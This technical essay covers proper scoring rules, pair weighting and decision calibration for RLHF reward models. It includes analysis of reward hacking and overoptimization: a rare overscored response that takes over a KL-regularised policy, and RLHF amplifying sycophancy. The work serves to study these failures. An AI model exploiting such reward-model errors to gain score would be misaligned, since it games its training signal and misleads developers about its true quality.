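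Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, give a general recipe with two parts. Let P = ∫ w(z) f(z) dz, and let f_w = w f / P be the forecast density reweighted towards the region of interest. Given a proper score S for densities and a proper score s for yes-or-no events, the weighted score is

w(y) S(f_w, y) + w(y) s(P, 1) + (1 − w(y)) s(P, 0).

The first term scores the shape of the forecast inside the region, and the other two score the predicted probability that the outcome falls there. Using log scores for both parts gives the censored likelihood, apart from a term that does not depend on the forecast.

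Both parts are necessary. Suppose 5% of outcomes are extreme, and a forecaster predicts their sizes correctly but gives extreme outcomes a total probability of 50%. Under the first term alone, this forecast would score as perfect. Under the log score, the other two terms add an expected penalty of 0.49.

The evaluator must also choose between the underlying scores. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) explains that the CRPS penalises a given relative error in proportion to the spread of outcomes. A region whose rainfall varies twice as much therefore has twice the influence on the average score. The log score's penalty for the same relative error does not depend on the spread.

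### A preference label has no tail

A preference label has only two possible values, A and B, and neither is extreme. Coding them as 1 and 0 turns the CRPS into the Brier score, and the threshold-weighted CRPS into the Brier score times a constant. Holzmann and Klar's recipe gives nothing new either. If the region of interest is "the annotator picks A", the forecast reweighted to that region gives A a probability of 1, so with the log score the recipe's first term is zero and only an ordinary score for a binary event remains.

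If annotators instead rate responses from 0 to 10 and a model predicts the distribution of ratings, a developer can use either score to emphasise ratings above 8. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) suggests setting such thresholds at quantiles of past outcomes, or using a weight that rises smoothly and never reaches zero. But this evaluates a forecast of ratings, which a preference model does not produce.

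For preference models, "tail" can mean preference probabilities near 0 or 1, or it can mean responses of unusually high quality. Best-of-N and weakly regularised training depend on the high-quality responses, but the weight function of a proper scoring rule can emphasise only the extreme probabilities.

If two excellent responses have true rewards of 3 and 2.8, annotators prefer the better one 55% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. If an excellent response has a reward of 3 and a poor one −1, they prefer the excellent one 98% of the time. The loss exp(−Δ) − Δ, which emphasises extreme probabilities, has a weight of about 16 at a threshold of 0.55 and about 2,600 at 0.98. It therefore mostly emphasises distinguishing excellent responses from poor ones, which is usually the easier task. Concentrating the weight near one half would not single out comparisons between excellent responses,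 because two poor responses with rewards of −1 and −1.2 also split annotators 55 to 45.

Distinguishing excellent responses from great ones is harder. Zhang and colleagues note that a rubric can easily give both the same score. To emphasise such pairs, a developer needs a weight that depends on the responses themselves.

### Which pair weights keep a loss proper

Let w(x, y, y′) be a positive weight that depends only on the prompt and the two responses. It multiplies the pair's loss by the same number whichever response wins, so the true probability η is still the best prediction and the weighted loss remains strictly proper. The threshold-weighted CRPS works on the same principle, since its weight depends on the threshold and not on the observed outcome.

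Weights that depend on the winner break this rule. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.7, and a developer doubles the weight of every label for A. The best prediction becomes

2 × 0.7 / (2 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.82.

The same shift occurs with cross-entropy, the Brier score and every other strictly proper loss.

A developer might do this by giving extra weight to comparisons that an excellent response won. If w(y) is the weight of a comparison won by response y, the weighted labels have log-odds of

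r*(A) − r*(B) + log w(A) − log w(B).

Training therefore learns r* + log w instead of r*. Doubling the weight of wins by excellent responses adds log 2, or 0.69, to each of their scores. KL-regularised training with β = 0.1 then multiplies their odds against other responses by a further 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The extra weight does not help distinguish one excellent response from another, because they all receive the same bonus. If the developer's test for excellence actually picks out long responses, those responses receive the bonus.

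Filtering can have the same effect. Suppose 50% of annotators strongly prefer A, 20% weakly prefer A, 10% strongly prefer B, and 20% weakly prefer B. Dropping the weak preferences leaves 50 labels for A for every 10 for B, so the model learns a probability of 0.83. That is correct for annotators with strong preferences, but the probability across all annotators is 0.70. Using win rates to identify excellent responses carries a similar risk, because a win can raise the weight of the comparison that produced it. Computing the win rates from separate labels prevents this.

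Weights based on surprise also depend on the winner. Suppose each label's weight is the probability the model gave to the losing response, and training treats this weight as a constant at each step. Training then settles where p/(1 − p) is the square root of η/(1 − η). For η = 0.7, the model predicts only 0.60. A weight that depends on p but is the same for both labels does not cause this bias, provided that training treats it as a constant. If training does not, the model could reduce its loss by changing the weight instead of improving the prediction.

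The ideal pair weights derived from regret pass the test, because they depend only on the responses and their true preference probability. So do the importance weights that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use to adapt a reward model to a new policy π. When both responses in each training pair come from the starting policy π₀, the weight is

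w = π(y|x) π(y′|x) / (π₀(y|x) π₀(y′|x)).

The probability that y beats y′ appears in both the old and the new distribution of labelled pairs, so it cancels from their ratio, and the weight is the same whichever response won.

Positive pair weights, like the choice between strictly proper losses, matter only when data are limited or the model cannot fit every preference probability. In those cases, the weights determine which pairs the model fits best. Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model usually cannot fit every preference probability, because the reward that describes human judgement generally lies outside the set of functions the model can represent.

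### The price in effective sample size

Weighting makes a data set behave like a smaller one. The effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

is the number of equally weighted pairs whose average loss would be as precise, if the loss is equally variable on every pair. When all the weights are equal, it is simply the number of pairs.

Suppose the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and π is the ideal policy for a given β. With Ackermann and colleagues' weights, 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 8,500 at β = 1, 400 at β = 0.1 and 16 at β = 0.02. The effective sample size therefore shrinks as the KL penalty weakens, even though errors among the best responses matter most when the penalty is weak.

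Ackermann and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound on the estimation error. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, W, and its random part shrinks as 1/√n with n pairs, so keeping that part constant requires W² times as many pairs. In the example, W is about 100 at β = 0.1, which means 10,000 times as many pairs. But the effective sample size falls by a factor of only 25, because few pairs have weights near the maximum.

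Two standard methods reduce the variance at the cost of some bias. The first raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. For a policy that solves the KL-regularised problem, taking the square root gives the same relative weights within each prompt as doubling β. In the example at β = 0.1, the square root increases the effective sample size from 400 to about 1,560, but the weights then suit the policy for β = 0.2. The second method replaces the old distribution in the weight's denominator with a mixture of the old and new distributions. With an equal mixture, no weight can exceed 2.

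### Mixing weighted and unweighted losses

A developer could give a weight of 1 to pairs of two excellent responses and 0 to all other pairs. That loss is proper but not strictly proper, because the scores of all other responses don't affect it. Nor would it change if every excellent response's score rose or fell by 10. Holzmann and Klar's first term has the same gap, because it evaluates the forecast inside the region but not the probability that the outcome falls there. Their other two terms close that gap, as comparisons between excellent and ordinary responses do for a reward model.

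*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss CRPS + γ · twCRPS, where twCRPS is the threshold-weighted CRPS and γ sets the emphasis on the tail. This sum is itself a threshold-weighted CRPS, with a weight of 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it, so it is strictly proper whenever the CRPS is.

The same approach works for pairs. If a developer draws both responses at random, about 1% of pairs contain two responses from the top 10%. For 10,000 pairs, the options are:

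| Extra weight γ on the top pairs | Top pairs' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 9 | 9% | 5,970 |
| 99 | 50% | 392 |
| Top pairs only | 100% | 100 |

Giving the top pairs moderate extra weight raises their share to nine times the original but reduces the effective sample size by 40%. Raising their share to half reduces the effective sample size by 96%. Collecting more comparisons of excellent responses avoids this loss, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such responses are rare under the starting policy, and that using those from a stronger model may lead a reward model to learn superficial features.

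Wessel and colleagues tested mixed losses on wind-speed forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceeded. With γ = 5, miscalibration above the threshold fell by 45% for a simple linear model and by 49% for each of two kinds of neural network. Overall CRPS worsened by only 0.09% to 0.15%. Overall calibration worsened by 14% for the linear model and improved slightly for the networks. In the linear model, penalising tail miscalibration directly reduced it by 65% but nearly tripled overall miscalibration.

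The experiment also closely parallels the case of reward models that have equal loss but produce different policies. Wessel and colleagues trained one of the networks 100 times with the same unweighted loss, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were well calibrated for strong winds and others severely miscalibrated. Adding the weighted score to the loss greatly reduced this variation. The experiment does not test whether a mixed loss would stabilise reward models in the same way, because preference labels, unlike wind speeds, have no outcome tail.

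### When weighting helps to compare models

Weighted scores are less reliable for deciding which of two models is better. Lerch and colleagues explain why using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the lemma implies that the most powerful test compares their ordinary log scores. A weighted score that discards detail below a threshold can only lose information.

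Even when both forecasts in their simulations were wrong and differed only in the upper tail, weighted scores did not consistently do better, and with very high thresholds they often favoured the worse forecast. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%. In 90% of samples of 100 observations, it never occurs. A forecaster who gave it half its true probability then gets a better censored likelihood score than one who gave the correct probability, because the score favours the lighter tail when the data contain no extremes.

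Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations leave out the situation in which weighting is useful. Someone who cares only about the upper tail should accept a forecast that is wrong elsewhere. They compare two forecasts of normally distributed data, one whose lower tail is too heavy and one whose upper tail is. The two errors are equally large, so unweighted scores rank the first forecast higher only about as often as chance would. Scores restricted to the upper tail can show that the first forecast is better, unless the threshold is so high that few observations exceed it. Holzmann and Klar also prove that the test based on the censored likelihood is the most powerful among tests whose scores depend only on the forecast within the chosen region.

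They found a similar pattern in Deutsche Bank's daily share returns. Two models of the returns had indistinguishable log scores overall (test statistic −0.39, where values beyond about ±2 are significant). For large losses alone, the censored likelihood favoured the model with a skewed distribution (test statistic 2.38).

Both situations occur with reward models. The two models in the four-response example had equal unweighted losses, and only weighting the pairs could distinguish them. In Gui and colleagues' audit, the failing models were poor across the whole ranking, so ordinary accuracy was enough to find them. Weighting is therefore most useful for comparing reward models that have similar overall losses but make errors in different places.

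### What an average score cannot detect

No proper score can assess certain properties of a tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, study properties such as the tail index, which describes how slowly probability falls as outcomes get larger. When two distributions are mixed, the mixture has the tail index of the heavier-tailed distribution, however small that distribution's share.

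Suppose the true distribution G has a light tail, and a forecaster predicts a mixture of 99.9999% G and 0.0001% of a heavy-tailed distribution. The forecast density is at least 0.999999 times the true one everywhere, so its expected log score is worse than that of G by at most about one millionth. But the forecast has the tail index of the heavy-tailed distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that the same problem affects every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, including the weighted ones. Reducing the share of the heavy-tailed part makes the difference in expected score as small as we like, without changing the forecast's tail index.

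An average loss over preference pairs is similarly insensitive to errors in the tail. Suppose a reward model scores one response in 10,000 too high by 5, which moves these poor responses to the top of the ranking. Only about one random pair in 5,000 includes such a response, and the slope of cross-entropy never exceeds 1, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001. But best-of-10,000 sampling returns one of these responses 63% of the time.

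Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think the theorem matters less for practical forecasting than it seems to. Adding a tiny share of a second distribution can also change the variance by any amount while barely affecting the expected score, yet nobody concludes that scoring rules are useless for ordinary data. No method can detect the second distribution in a sample too small to contain anything from it. They add that most users want to predict something like the largest rainfall in a year, which is less remote than a limit. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves note that high quantiles are easier to assess.

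The same distinction applies to best-of-N. With N = 16, the overscored responses in the example would appear in only 0.16% of selections. The theorem becomes relevant when a developer wants a guarantee for every N.

### Scoring the largest observations

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, show that scores can identify a tail index if they are applied to ratios of the largest observations rather than to the full distribution. Their method divides each of the k largest of n observations by the (k + 1)th largest. If the original tail falls as a power of size, these ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding v is v^(−1/ξ). The tail index ξ is the only unknown, so a strictly proper score can compare candidate values.

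As the sample size n grows, k must grow too, but more slowly, so that the threshold moves further into the tail while the number of observations above it increases. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger prove that, under these conditions, the average score converges to its expected value for the limiting tail, so the correct index eventually has the best average score. With the log score, the best value of ξ is the average logarithm of the k ratios. This is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extremes.

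The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming a power-law tail and raising the threshold as data accumulate. A fixed threshold, as in Holzmann and Klar's scores, would not be enough. But the assumption does not remove the need for data. In the mixture where the heavy-tailed part has a share of one in a million, it takes about 50 million observations to get 50 from that part.

In simulations, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tried to pick the true index, 1, from four candidates between 0.8 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the method did not reliably pick the true index. With 100,000, it succeeded in all 100 trials at every k they tried for one distribution, but for another it was reliable only when k was a small share of the sample.

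Preference labels have no largest observations, so the method cannot use them directly. A developer could apply it to the learned scores of many sampled responses, but a heavy tail of scores may reflect either excellent responses or large errors. Measuring the tail of the errors requires true rewards, which are available when a gold model replaces human judges. Even then, the ratios depend on the arbitrary constant added to each prompt's scores. If the three highest scores are 12, 11 and 10, the ratios to the third are 1.2 and 1.1. Subtracting 9 from every score changes them to 3 and 2 without changing the preference model's predictions.

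## Decision calibration: predictions that can be trusted when acted on

Weighted losses change how a model learns. A developer can instead correct the trained model's predictions so that people who act on them get the results they expect. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) formally defined this goal and called it decision calibration.

### Predicted loss and actual loss

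The paper's example is a hospital that uses someone else's model to predict which of seven skin conditions a patient has. The hospital's loss function differs from the training loss because it assigns a far greater loss to leaving a melanoma untreated than to treating a harmless mole. The hospital uses the predicted probabilities to compute the expected loss of treating and of not treating, then chooses the action with the lower expected loss. In a simulation with a real image classifier, the hospital's actual loss was usually much higher than the predictions implied.

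Let p be the predicted probabilities for a patient, Y the patient's actual condition, and Ỹ an imaginary condition drawn with probabilities p. A decision rule δ turns p into an action, and ℓ(Y, a) is the loss from taking action a when the condition is Y. The predictions are decision calibrated for a set of losses if

E[ℓ(Ỹ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p))]

for every loss ℓ in the set and every rule δ that would be optimal for some loss in the set if the predictions were true. The hospital can compute the left side in advance. The right side is the loss it actually incurs.

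Decision calibration also means that the hospital cannot do better by borrowing another rule from the set. If δ is the hospital's own best rule according to the predictions and δ′ is any other, then

actual loss of δ = predicted loss of δ ≤ predicted loss of δ′ = actual loss of δ′.

The guarantee holds on average over patients, not for each patient. It also covers only rules that use the predictions, so a doctor who looks at the image may still do better.

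Full calibration is stricter. It requires that, among all patients who receive the same predicted probabilities, each condition occurs exactly as often as predicted. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, explains that no rule based only on fully calibrated predictions does better on average than treating them as the true probabilities, whatever the decision maker's losses. Zhao, Kim and colleagues prove that full calibration is the same as decision calibration for every possible loss. Checking for full calibration can take an enormous amount of data, because the number of distinct predictions can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Decision makers who choose among only a few actions do not need full calibration.

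### The recalibration algorithm

A rule with K actions divides the possible predictions into K regions, one for each action. The boundaries are flat, because the expected loss of an action is linear in the probabilities. For a given rule, the largest gap between predicted and actual loss, over all losses of a fixed size, depends only on the average prediction error in each region. The algorithm therefore searches for a bad division instead of checking every loss:

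1. Find the division into K regions with the largest total error, counting each region's average error in proportion to its share of the cases.
2. In each region, compute the average difference between outcomes and predictions.
3. Add that difference to every prediction in the region, keeping the results valid probabilities.
4. Repeat until no division has a total error above a chosen tolerance ε.

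Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted chance of melanoma is above 20%. Among those it treats, the average prediction is 50%, but only 40% have melanoma. The algorithm subtracts 10 percentage points from each of these predictions. A patient at 25% falls to 15% and no longer qualifies for treatment, so the group changes and the algorithm must check the errors again.

Each correction lowers the mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process ends. Zhao, Kim and colleagues prove that it takes at most on the order of K/ε² rounds. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of outcomes and 1/ε. Apart from sampling error, the corrected predictions have no higher squared error than the original ones.

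That last guarantee matters because a useless model can be perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that always predicting the overall average satisfies the definition, even though it doesn't distinguish one case from another.

On the skin images, with three actions and 500 randomly generated losses, the algorithm needed about five rounds. It narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss more than a standard recalibration method did. The actual loss fell only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, so recalibration mainly improved the hospital's knowledge of its losses rather than its decisions. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the algorithm still helped with 1,000 categories, but it helped less and overfitted more easily.

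### What miscalibration costs

The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between a predicted probability and how often the event occurs when that probability is predicted. ECE doesn't depend on how the predictions are used. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and 80% of those with a 60% forecast, so the ECE is 0.2. The person in the earlier umbrella decision loses nothing from this error, because correcting the forecasts would never move them across her threshold of 50%. But she would expect to choose correctly 60% of the time and actually do so 80% of the time, so the forecasts are not decision calibrated for her.

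Someone else may lose from the same forecasts. Suppose he can bet on rain or on dry weather, receiving 1 if he is right, or take a guaranteed payoff of 0.61. If he trusts the forecasts, he takes the 0.61. With corrected forecasts he would bet and earn 0.8 on average, so miscalibration lowers his average payoff by 0.19.

Hu and Wu define calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if each prediction were replaced by its actual frequency. In this example it is 0.2, which the bettor's loss approaches as the certain payoff falls towards 0.6. CDL is zero only when the predictions are fully calibrated, and in general

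ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

CDL can be much smaller than ECE. Suppose a forecaster spreads 10,000 predictions evenly over 100 values between 0 and 1, and each value is wrong by 0.1. The ECE is 0.1, but the loss on the umbrella decision is only about 0.01, because only forecasts within 0.1 of one half can lead to a wrong choice. Hu and Wu show that the loss is similarly small for every bounded decision, since no single decision depends on the errors at every forecast value.

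Very small errors can also do great harm, as in the earlier example where forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% always led to the wrong choice. Hartline and colleagues prove that adding suitable random noise to the predictions limits this harm, reducing CDL to the order of √ε when the predictions lie within an average distance ε of a calibrated set. No method that adjusts each prediction separately can guarantee a better rate.

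### Estimating the loss from data

If a model with continuous outputs never makes the same prediction twice, no finite sample can show how often the outcome occurs for each prediction. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that CDL cannot be estimated in that case, even roughly. They instead ask how much a decision maker could gain from a limited family of corrections to the model's predictions.

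Requiring the corrections to be increasing prevents overfitting, and the number of samples needed then grows roughly as 1/ε² for a tolerance of ε. The same is true of corrections that rise and fall, provided that they cross each level only a limited number of times. Smoothness alone is not enough, because a smooth function can still move just above and below a decision threshold and so fit the chance outcomes in any finite sample.

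Pool Adjacent Violators, a method from 1955, finds the best increasing correction. It sorts the cases by prediction and averages neighbouring outcomes until none are out of order. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the method averages the middle two outcomes and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result does about as well as any other increasing correction under every bounded proper loss. A developer who recalibrates this way therefore does not have to decide which of those losses matters.

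### Reward models and their decision makers

To apply decision calibration to a reward model, a developer has to name the decisions. Here the decision makers are the values of N in best-of-N and the values of β in KL-regularised training that the developer might use. The payoff is the true reward r* of the response that the policy produces, and the score r is the prediction of that payoff. The reward model is decision calibrated for these policies if, for each of them,

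average score of the policy's responses = average true reward of the policy's responses.

Each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant, which the developer can choose so that the two averages agree for the starting policy. The condition then requires the predicted gain from each N or β to equal the actual gain.

The condition becomes stricter as the set grows. For best-of-N, let S(u) be the average score and Q(u) the average true reward of responses at position u in the ranking. The condition for one value of N is

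∫₀¹ (S(u) − Q(u)) N u^(N−1) du = 0.

If this holds only for N = 4 and N = 16, errors at different positions can cancel. S and Q must be equal at almost every position if it holds for every N, because no non-zero error averages to zero under all of these weights. Calibration for every N is therefore equivalent to full calibration of the scores by position, just as calibration for every loss is equivalent to full calibration of probabilities.

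Full calibration also helps with KL-regularised training. It means that, for each prompt, the responses with any given score have an average true reward equal to that score. If a policy chooses responses by score alone, its expected score then equals its expected true reward. Training on the scores gives the best such policy at the chosen β, though a reward model that uses more information about the responses may give a better one.

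Calibration on the original data does not ensure any of this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example of a model that is accurate and calibrated on past data from randomly assigned treatments but recommends the most extreme treatment, whose true benefit is zero. Few past cases received treatments close to that one, so the model's large error there barely affected its average accuracy.

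### The winner's curse

Scores can mislead a developer even if their errors average zero. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent, zero-mean noise, and that both are Gaussian with equal variance. If a response scores 2 above the mean, its true reward is on average only 1 above the mean. The noise varies as much as the true reward does, so each contributes half of the excess on average.

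More generally, if the true reward has variance σ² and the noise has variance τ², the expected true reward given a score lies σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the way from the mean to that score. Although the noise averages zero among responses with the same true reward, it averages above zero among high-scoring responses, because selecting by score favours responses with positive noise. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

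The table shows the effect under best-of-N when both variances are 1. All values are relative to the mean.

| N | Average score of the selected response | Its average true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same formula for systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best, and credits the idea to Smith and Winkler's 2006 work on the "optimizer's curse". It adds that accepting a change only if it tests better than the current version can make the bias worse. Suppose a change does harm of size 1, and the test is unbiased but adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. When the change passes, the test shows an average improvement of 0.53, which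 overstates the true effect by 1.53.

Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller than predicted, but true reward still rises with N, so the noise cannot explain overoptimization. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that other kinds of error must also have been present in their experiments.

We can detect the exaggeration from preference labels. Suppose annotators in the same example follow the Bradley-Terry model. When the learned score difference is 2, the preference model predicts that 88% of annotators will choose the higher-scored response, but only 70% do. Recalibrating the probability to 70% gives a score difference of 0.83, while the average true difference is 1. Even perfectly calibrated preference probabilities do not quite give calibrated rewards, because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging rewards.

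### What recalibration can repair

In the Gaussian example, halving every score's distance from the mean makes the scores decision calibrated for every N. But neither this nor any other strictly increasing correction improves the choices, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, explains that regret depends on which option the decision maker selects, not on the value she assigns to it.

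Recalibrated scores can still improve decisions about how many samples to draw. In the example, going from 16 samples to 100 appears to gain 1.05 but actually gains 0.52. If the extra samples are worth drawing only for a gain above 0.8, a developer using the raw scores would draw them, while one using the corrected scores would not. Recalibration would also help a developer who sends a prompt to a human expert whenever the best score falls below a threshold.

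Strictly increasing corrections preserve the ranking, so they cannot help when the highest-scored responses are bad. In the earlier case, the top 0.2% of scores for a prompt all belong to wrong answers. Replacing each score with the average true reward at that score would move these answers to the bottom, but that correction is not increasing. Pool Adjacent Violators would give them the same score as the responses ranked just below, and best-of-N would have to choose among them at random. Both repairs require labels from the very top of the ranking, and a developer has to sample about 50,000 responses to find 100 in the top 0.2%.

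Under KL-regularised training, rescaling does change the policy, because halving the scores is the same as doubling β. In the Gaussian example with β = 1, the results are:

| Training reward | Gain in true reward | KL penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Learned score, halved | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the raw scores, the policy moves so far that the penalty cancels the whole gain. Halving the scores cuts regret from 0.50 to 0.25. Rescaling cannot remove the remaining regret, which comes from noise that changes the order of the responses. A developer who already tries several values of β and measures the true reward of each policy gains nothing from rescaling, because changing β can produce the same policies.

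The equivalence holds for the exact solution, which real training may not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers restarting training from the current policy. In theory, k rounds are the same as one round with β/k. In the paper's experiments, restarting reached a significantly higher true reward than lowering β.

### Corrections that differ between responses

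A correction can change which response wins only if it treats responses with similar scores differently. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) found that reward models overscore the outputs of certain language models, particularly ones already trained on preferences. It used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous responses, to estimate how often people prefer each language model. It then added one offset to the scores of all the overscored model's responses, chosen so that the model's average predicted win rate against a reference model matched the human one. For example, if a response from the overscored model leads by 3.2 to 3.0, an offset of −0.5 lowers its score to 2.7, and the other response wins.

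The researchers used the corrected scores to relabel pairs of responses and trained the reward models further on them. The most biased of the five reward models improved from 68.7% to 73.9% on a benchmark's chat questions. Training on the same pairs with uncorrected labels brought it only to 68.9%, so the correction accounts for nearly all the gain. The least biased model's score barely changed. A policy trained with DPO on the corrected scores gained 2.4 points on an instruction-following test.

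A single offset makes a group's scores right on average, but that may not be enough for a policy that selects the highest-scoring responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, under a weak KL penalty, a few responses that agree with a user's mistake can dominate the trained policy if their scores are extremely high. This can happen even if responses that correct the mistake score higher on average. An offset that fixed the group's average would still leave those few responses near the top.

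Multicalibration, which Gopalan and Hu also survey, requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups, such as long responses or programming prompts. A developer could combine it with decision calibration by requiring scores to be right on average for the selected responses in each group. Long but poor responses would then lose the advantage their length gave them. The developer would still have to identify the relevant groups and label enough responses in each.

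### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have trained or tested a preference-based reward model for decision calibration across a set of best-of-N budgets and KL strengths, although some experiments already include the necessary measurements. For example, Gao and colleagues measured both learned and gold scores. Each policy's calibration error is the gap between the two, once they are on the same scale. They did not use this gap to correct the scores.

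*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot control, comes close to decision calibration for best-of-N selection. It chooses among 75 candidate actions using a score with two components. To set the components' weights, it replays every candidate in a simulator and compares weightings by the true reward of the actions they select. Changing the weights can change which action is selected, unlike rescaling the total score. But the method looks for the weights that lead to the best choices, and does not require the scores to predict the reward of those choices accurately.

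In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report the nearest test for reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward was another model's probability that each answer was correct. They calibrated these probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then held the correction fixed. Because the problems had known answers, they could compare the reward with whether each answer was correct for all 25,600 answers the policy produced during training.

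The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. With a more conventional judge built on the same model, it was 9 to 13 points below. ECE was 0.074 for the new reward and 0.141 for the conventional one. The new reward therefore came close to satisfying the condition for each policy along one training run, but the experiment did not vary β or test best-of-N.

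Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new reward and to 75.5% with the conventional judge, but the 1.3-point gap between the two is within the statistical uncertainty. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to each problem, so an error shared by all eight has no effect. In 57% of cases, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy had little to learn from a better reward. The researchers work for the company that built the judge, and they ran each version only once.

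The calibration also did not carry over to harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy usually failed, the predicted probability of a correct answer averaged 28%, but only 17% of answers were correct. In a separate test on programming tasks, answers that the judge rated above 90% before calibration were correct 74% of the time. Refitting the correction with 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE on these tasks from 0.142 to 0.090.

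## What low error on the training pairs cannot guarantee

Reweighting the loss or recalibrating the scores adds no information about responses that the labels don't cover. A policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that orders every response correctly.

### When low error bounds regret

Coverage is the extent to which the training pairs include the responses that the optimised policy will produce. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when coverage is poor. It uses the term error-regret mismatch for low error on the data combined with high regret. It measures error as the average absolute difference between r and r* over the data, divided by the range of true rewards.

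A sufficiently low error provably guarantees low regret if the data include every possible choice. To see why, suppose there is a single prompt, true rewards run from 0 to 1, and the policy returns the highest-scored response, which is worse than the best one by L. The reward model must have scored that response at least as high as the best one, so the model's errors on the two add up to at least L. If every response makes up at least a share d of the data, the average error is at least d · L. An average error below d · L therefore guarantees a regret below L.

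This guarantee is very demanding. With 1,000 equally common responses, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a harmful reward model to stay below it. If a bad response makes up less than a share ε of the data, a reward model can rank it first and still have an average error below ε. Changing the data distribution may not help. If a prompt has more than 1/ε bad responses, at least one of them must have a share below ε, and language models can produce an enormous number of bad responses. This worst-case result shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not how often training finds one.

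### A rare response that takes over

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A has a true reward of 1, B has 0 and C has −2. The starting policy produces A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. A reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 3, perhaps because C is long and confidently worded, like many good responses in the data.

Among pairs of different responses from the starting policy, only 0.4% include C. The reward model therefore orders 99.6% of these pairs correctly, and its cross-entropy is 0.589, compared with 0.581 for the true reward. KL-regularised training with its scores gives these results:

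| β | Share of C | True reward | True reward if trained on r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 85% | −1.56 | 0.98 |

With 100 comparisons for this prompt, there is a 67% chance that none of them includes C. In that case, C's score depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from other responses. Changing the loss or the pair weights cannot reliably correct that score, because no labelled comparison includes C.

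### What the KL penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when training penalises moving away from the starting policy. The exact solution of KL-regularised training explains why. If the starting policy produces a response with small probability q, and the reward model scores it s above all the others, training multiplies its odds by e^(s/β). Its probability reaches one half when s is about β log(1/q).

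That lead is 6.9β for a response with a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8β for one in a million. Making the response 1,000 times rarer only doubles the error needed, but if the data come from the starting policy, it also cuts the error's contribution to the average by a factor of 500. So errors on rarer responses can do the same damage while adding less to the measured error.

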